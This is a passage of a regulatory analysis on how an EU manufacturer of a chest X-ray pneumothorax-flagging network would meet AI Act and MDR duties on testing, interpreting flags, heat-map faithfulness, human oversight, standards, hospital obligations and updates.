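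Section 23 requires the labels and instructions to state the device's intended purpose, the patients and users it is for, its performance, the remaining risks and any special training users need, in terms the intended users readily understand. Neither section requires the company to explain an output.

### Testing the network before sale

The clinical evaluation has to show that air between the lung and the chest wall indicates a pneumothorax (which nobody disputes), that the network detects it on X-rays, and that patients benefit when radiologists use the network. Under Article 9(8) of the AI Act, the company must define its metrics and thresholds before it tests.

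The manufacturer requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 80% for sensitivity (the share of cases the network finds) and above 93% for specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves unflagged). It then collects 1,200 X-rays from six hospitals that supplied no training images, and uses CT scans to determine who had a pneumothorax. The network finds 180 of the 200 cases, a sensitivity of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 93%). It correctly leaves 950 of the other 1,000 patients unflagged, a specificity of 95% (93.5% to 96.2%), so it meets both requirements.

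These percentages depend heavily on which patients the company tests. Including patients with a chest drain could hide a high miss rate among untreated patients, so the company should test only patients without one. It must also decide in advance whether to count collapses that show up on a CT scan but are too small to see on an X-ray, because counting them lowers the sensitivity of any network.

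The company's claimed benefit is that X-rays showing a pneumothorax are read sooner by radiologists. Accuracy tests cannot show this, so the company also has to measure waiting times in hospitals that use the network.

### What a flag means on a ward and in an emergency unit

A radiologist who reads "specificity 95%" in the instructions may well mistake it for the chance that a flag is right. That chance also depends on how common pneumothorax is among her patients. The table applies the company's results to 1,000 patients on a general ward, where 2% have a pneumothorax, and to 1,000 in an emergency unit, where 20% do.

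| Per 1,000 patients | General ward | Emergency unit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a pneumothorax | 20 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 49 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18 of 67 (27%) | 180 of 220 (82%) |
| Cases among unflagged patients | 2 of 933 | 20 of 780 |

A hospital with a different share of cases can work out its own figure:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = odds before × 0.90 / 0.05 = odds before × 18

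On the ward, the odds that a patient has a pneumothorax are 20 to 980 before a flag. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives odds of 360 to 980 after a flag, so about 27% of flags are right. Half would be right if just over 5% of patients had a pneumothorax.

The 27% is uncertain too. If the true specificity is 93.5%, the bottom of its confidence interval, 22% of flags on the ward are correct, and if it is 96.2%, 33% are. Varying the sensitivity across its interval changes the figure by only about one percentage point either way. A company that wants to sell to general wards should therefore test many more patients without a pneumothorax.

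Scores have the same problem as flags. Suppose the company checked its scores on patients of whom 20% had a pneumothorax, and 88 in 100 X-rays with scores near 0.88 showed one. On the ward, where pneumothorax is less common, a patient with the same score would have only about a 37% chance of having one, even if the X-rays were otherwise alike. The company could show only the flag, or let each hospital enter the share of its own patients who have a pneumothorax so the software can correct the score.

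All of this belongs in the instructions for use. The company could satisfy the AI Act's duty to declare its accuracy by printing 90% and 95%. But Article 13 is about whether the hospital can interpret the output, and a radiologist on the ward who thinks a flag is nearly always right has misinterpreted it. A few sentences would prevent this:

> Flags are more often right where pneumothorax is common. If 2 in 100 of your patients have one, you can expect about one flag in four to be right. If 20 in 100 do, you can expect about four in five to be right. The device misses about one pneumothorax in ten, so an X-ray without a flag may still show one.

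On the narrow reading of Article 13, this passage provides much of what the company needs to show compliance. On the broad reading, the company would still need the passage but would also have to give reasons for each output.

### Whether to add heat maps

*MDCG 2025-6* is more demanding about explanation than the AI Act. It describes transparency and explainability as "not only expectations but binding obligations" for high-risk devices, and expects manufacturers to ensure that hospitals can understand the logic and behaviour of the AI. It also mentions interpretation tools, without the Act's qualifiers "where applicable" and "available". This is close to the duty on a system's functioning that the negotiators removed from Article 13. The guidance cannot restore that duty, but a notified body that uses the guidance will expect the company's file to address explanation.

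The obvious response is to add Grad-CAM heat maps, but many such maps fail tests of faithfulness. The company should add them only if they pass tests that it designs, with pass marks, before it sees any results:

- The maps change when the company scrambles the network's weights.
- Hiding the highlighted area lowers the score clearly more than hiding a random area of the same size.
- Reviewers can tell from the maps which of two networks relies on an artificial tube that engineers pasted into the training images.
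- Radiologists overrule wrong flags at least as often with the maps as without them.

Suppose the maps pass the first two tests. When the artificial tube crosses the middle of the lung, reviewers pick the right network in 93 of 100 pairs. When it runs along the lung's edge, where a real drain may also lie, they pick the right one in 58, hardly better than guessing. The maps don't show the difference between a drain and a collapsed lung in the place where the radiologist most needs to see it.

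The company should then leave the maps off the radiologist's screen, though its engineers can still use them to audit the network. It should record the tests, the pass marks and the reason for the decision in the technical file, and state plainly in the instructions that the device does not explain individual flags. Selling the maps anyway under a label such as "why this X-ray was flagged" could also breach Article 7 of the MDR, which forbids manufacturers from misleading users by claiming functions that a device does not have.

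On the narrow reading, a network without heat maps complies if its instructions are good. On the broad reading, the company has to show that the radiologist can judge an individual flag in some other way. It can reasonably answer that she can look for the lung edge herself. It could also train the network to outline the area where it predicts air. The outline is another prediction and doesn't explain how the network computed the score, but the company can check outlines against CT scans and publish how often they are right. For a thin rim of air, an accurate outline would probably help a radiologist more than a coarse heat map.

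### Oversight measures in the product

Under *MDCG 2025-6*, a company can treat human oversight as a risk control, and the MDR's order of priority then applies. The company should reduce a risk through design if it can, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through information. A sentence in the manual about automation bias is therefore the weakest measure. A summary of the guidance by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), adds that a stop button alone is not an oversight strategy.

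For a network that sorts X-rays, the main risk is that a patient it misses waits longer than she would have without the software. Suppose X-rays used to wait 90 minutes on average, flagged ones now wait 15, and radiologists read as many as before. Unflagged X-rays then wait about 95 minutes on the ward and about 111 in the emergency unit, where the network flags more than a fifth of patients. The company can limit this harm by building in a rule that moves any X-ray to the front of the queue once it has waited an hour.

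Automation bias is harder to prevent through design. The company could hide the outline until the radiologist has recorded her own opinion, but it can't hide the flag, because an X-ray's place at the front of the queue reveals it. Mixing some unflagged X-rays into the front would make that position less informative, but it would also briefly delay flagged patients.

The software could also warn the radiologist when an image is unlike those in the training data, and warn the hospital when the number of flags is unusual. The company expects about 67 flags per 1,000 X-rays on the ward, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 90. A count that high might be due to a new scanner or simply an influx of trauma patients, so someone should investigate.

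### Standards for transparency and oversight

A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the part of the law that the standard covers. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on transparency and human oversight, among other subjects. The first to appear, EN 18286, supports compliance with Article 17, on quality management systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology regulation. The company can use it to show that its procedures comply, but not that a radiologist can interpret the device's flags.

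The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in November 2026, according to the German standards institute, DIN. DIN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments. The contents list includes relevant sections on overloaded staff, testing for automation bias, and help with interpreting outputs. But the sections on automation bias and interpretation all begin on the same page, so the draft is unlikely to contain a detailed test protocol or numerical pass marks.

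The final version could come quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry. The committee then deals with comments in the next version. If that happens here, companies may have to work with a first edition whose faults reviewers have already pointed out.

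The standard for transparency is further behind. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft, prEN 18229-2, but describes its contents only as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. Such a general standard is unlikely to settle how much a radiologist needs to know about a flag.

ISO and IEC have published more on explanation, but mostly as vocabulary and guidance. Their technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, describes aims and methods but does not set a level that a product must reach. *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) presents a taxonomy of transparency, now also a European standard, that companies can use to organise documentation and audits. ISO and IEC also have a guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, whose draft was open for comment until February 2026 (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, 2025).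 Germany has a national specification, *DIN SPEC 91528:2026-08 Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena et al., 2026). The company can cite any of these as evidence of good practice, but none creates a presumption that it complies with Articles 13 and 14.

Without a suitable standard to follow, the company has to justify its own methods. Under Article 17(1)(e) of the AI Act, it must document how it will meet the Act's requirements. A clear account of why it chose its tests and pass marks may be the most important part of the file.

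### What the hospital has to do

Article 26 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, requires the hospital to use the network according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Because the hospital controls which images the network receives, it must also make sure they suit the intended purpose. If the company tested the network only on adults' X-rays from fixed machines, the hospital should not send it children's X-rays or bedside images from portable machines.

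The hospital must also monitor the network and, where relevant, report its findings to the company. It can compare every flag with the radiologist's report. If it sees 40 correct flags per 1,000 ward X-rays instead of 18, its patients differ from those in the example and the figures in the instructions need adjusting. If it sees 18 correct flags and 150 false alarms, something may be wrong with the network. If the hospital has reason to believe that normal use endangers patients, it must stop using the network and inform the company and the authorities without undue delay.

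The hospital must keep the network's logs for at least six months, if it controls them, while the company must keep its technical file for ten years. A patient who learns after a year that the network missed her collapsed lung may therefore find the instructions but no record of her score, unless another law or the hospital's own policy required longer storage.

The hospital must tell affected staff and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. It must also use the instructions when it carries out a data protection impact assessment. Article 27 requires public hospitals to assess the effect of Annex III systems on fundamental rights, which applies here only if the network counts as an emergency triage system.

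*MDCG 2025-6* describes an obligation to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced that obligation with a weaker duty to take measures that support AI literacy. The hospital must still give the radiologists who oversee the network the training they need to do so, and the company should recommend what that training covers.

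A hospital can become the provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and changing the system's intended purpose counts as a substantial modification. A hospital that retrained the network on its own X-rays would probably become the provider, and so would one that let the network clear low-scoring X-rays without a radiologist. The original company would then have to cooperate with the hospital, for example by explaining the network's known failures.

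A hospital that builds its own network can use it without involving a notified body if it meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR. *MDCG 2025-6* concludes that such an in-house device is not high-risk under the AI Act, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to it. A radiologist could therefore have weaker legal protection with her own hospital's pneumothorax network than with a commercial one that works the same way. The two groups that issued the guidance have promised more advice on in-house AI.

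### When the network changes

The company will want to retrain the network as hospitals buy new scanners. It has to check each update against two laws. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The MDR has its own rules on which changes need the notified body's approval, and the two tests can give different answers. Under a cautious reading of both, the results would be roughly these:

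| Change | New assessment under the AI Act? | New check under the MDR? |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch, same weights | No | Usually not |
| Retraining within a plan that the notified body has assessed | No | No, according to *MDCG 2025-6* |
| The same retraining without a plan | Probably, if it affects accuracy or oversight | Probably |
| Use on children or on images from portable machines | Yes, because the purpose changes | Yes |
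| Adding heat maps to the radiologist's screen | Probably, because it changes how she interprets a flag | Probably |

A plan for future changes is therefore valuable. The company might commit to retraining once a year on X-rays from the same types of machine, and to releasing the new version only if it meets the original thresholds on new test images and loses no more than three points of sensitivity in any patient group. It has to describe these planned changes in both the instructions and the technical file.

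*MDCG 2025-6* discusses such plans for systems that continue to learn after sale, but this network stays fixed between releases. The Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the company planned in the original assessment, so a plan should work for this network too. It is less certain that a plan also removes the need for approval under the MDR. The guidance says it does, but the exception comes from the AI Act, and a notified body might want a basis for it in device law.

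An update can introduce new errors even when accuracy improves. Suppose the old version found 180 of 200 cases and the new one finds 182. The new version might find 14 cases that the old one missed and miss 12 that the old one found. A radiologist who has learned where the old version fails would then watch for the wrong mistakes. The company should publish the kinds of cases that the new version misses. It should also repeat its tests of the outlines and any heat maps, because a map that was faithful to the old weights may not be faithful to the new ones.

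The transition rules give some companies a reason not to update their networks, because a network on sale before 2 August 2028 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. *MDCG 2025-6* counted every copy separately, so a copy sold after that date would have had to comply. The 2026 amendment clarified that one unit on the market in time is enough, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A company could sell a single copy in July 2028, keep selling the same design for years, and put off retraining that would make the network safer.

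### Questions for the company and for regulators

A notified body that opened the file could reasonably ask the company:

- Why is the network class IIb and not class III?
- How many test patients had a chest drain, and what is the sensitivity without them?
- Did the company set its pass marks before it saw the results?
- What share of flags will be right in the hospitals that are going to buy the network, and do the instructions say so?
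- Did the company test radiologists with wrong outputs, and how often did they notice?
- Did it try an interpretable model or a heat map, and why did it reject them?
- How long can an unflagged X-ray wait?

The company can answer all of these questions with evidence or a documented decision, but it can't yet be sure of the answers to several others. No harmonised standard specifies how faithful a heat map must be, or how many wrong outputs radiologists must catch for oversight to be effective. The Commission has yet to issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, and somebody will then have to work out how they apply to devices.

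It is also unclear whether a patient could get an explanation under Article 86, which covers only Annex III systems, if the network counts as emergency triage. For a device that falls under both Annex I and Annex III, *MDCG 2025-6* states that Annex I alone should prevail. The passage concerns the choice of assessment procedure, and a triage system is one of its examples. A hospital might cite it to refuse the patient's request. The patient could reply that a rule about the manufacturer's assessment procedure doesn't affect her rights.

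Another gap is that hospitals may not report misses when the company has already declared a miss rate. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm. If a patient dies after the network misses her pneumothorax, the hospital may say that nothing malfunctioned, because the instructions give a miss rate of one in ten. But the word "incident" is broad enough to cover her death. If hospitals don't report such cases, the company will find it much harder to notice that the miss rate has risen from one in ten to one in five.
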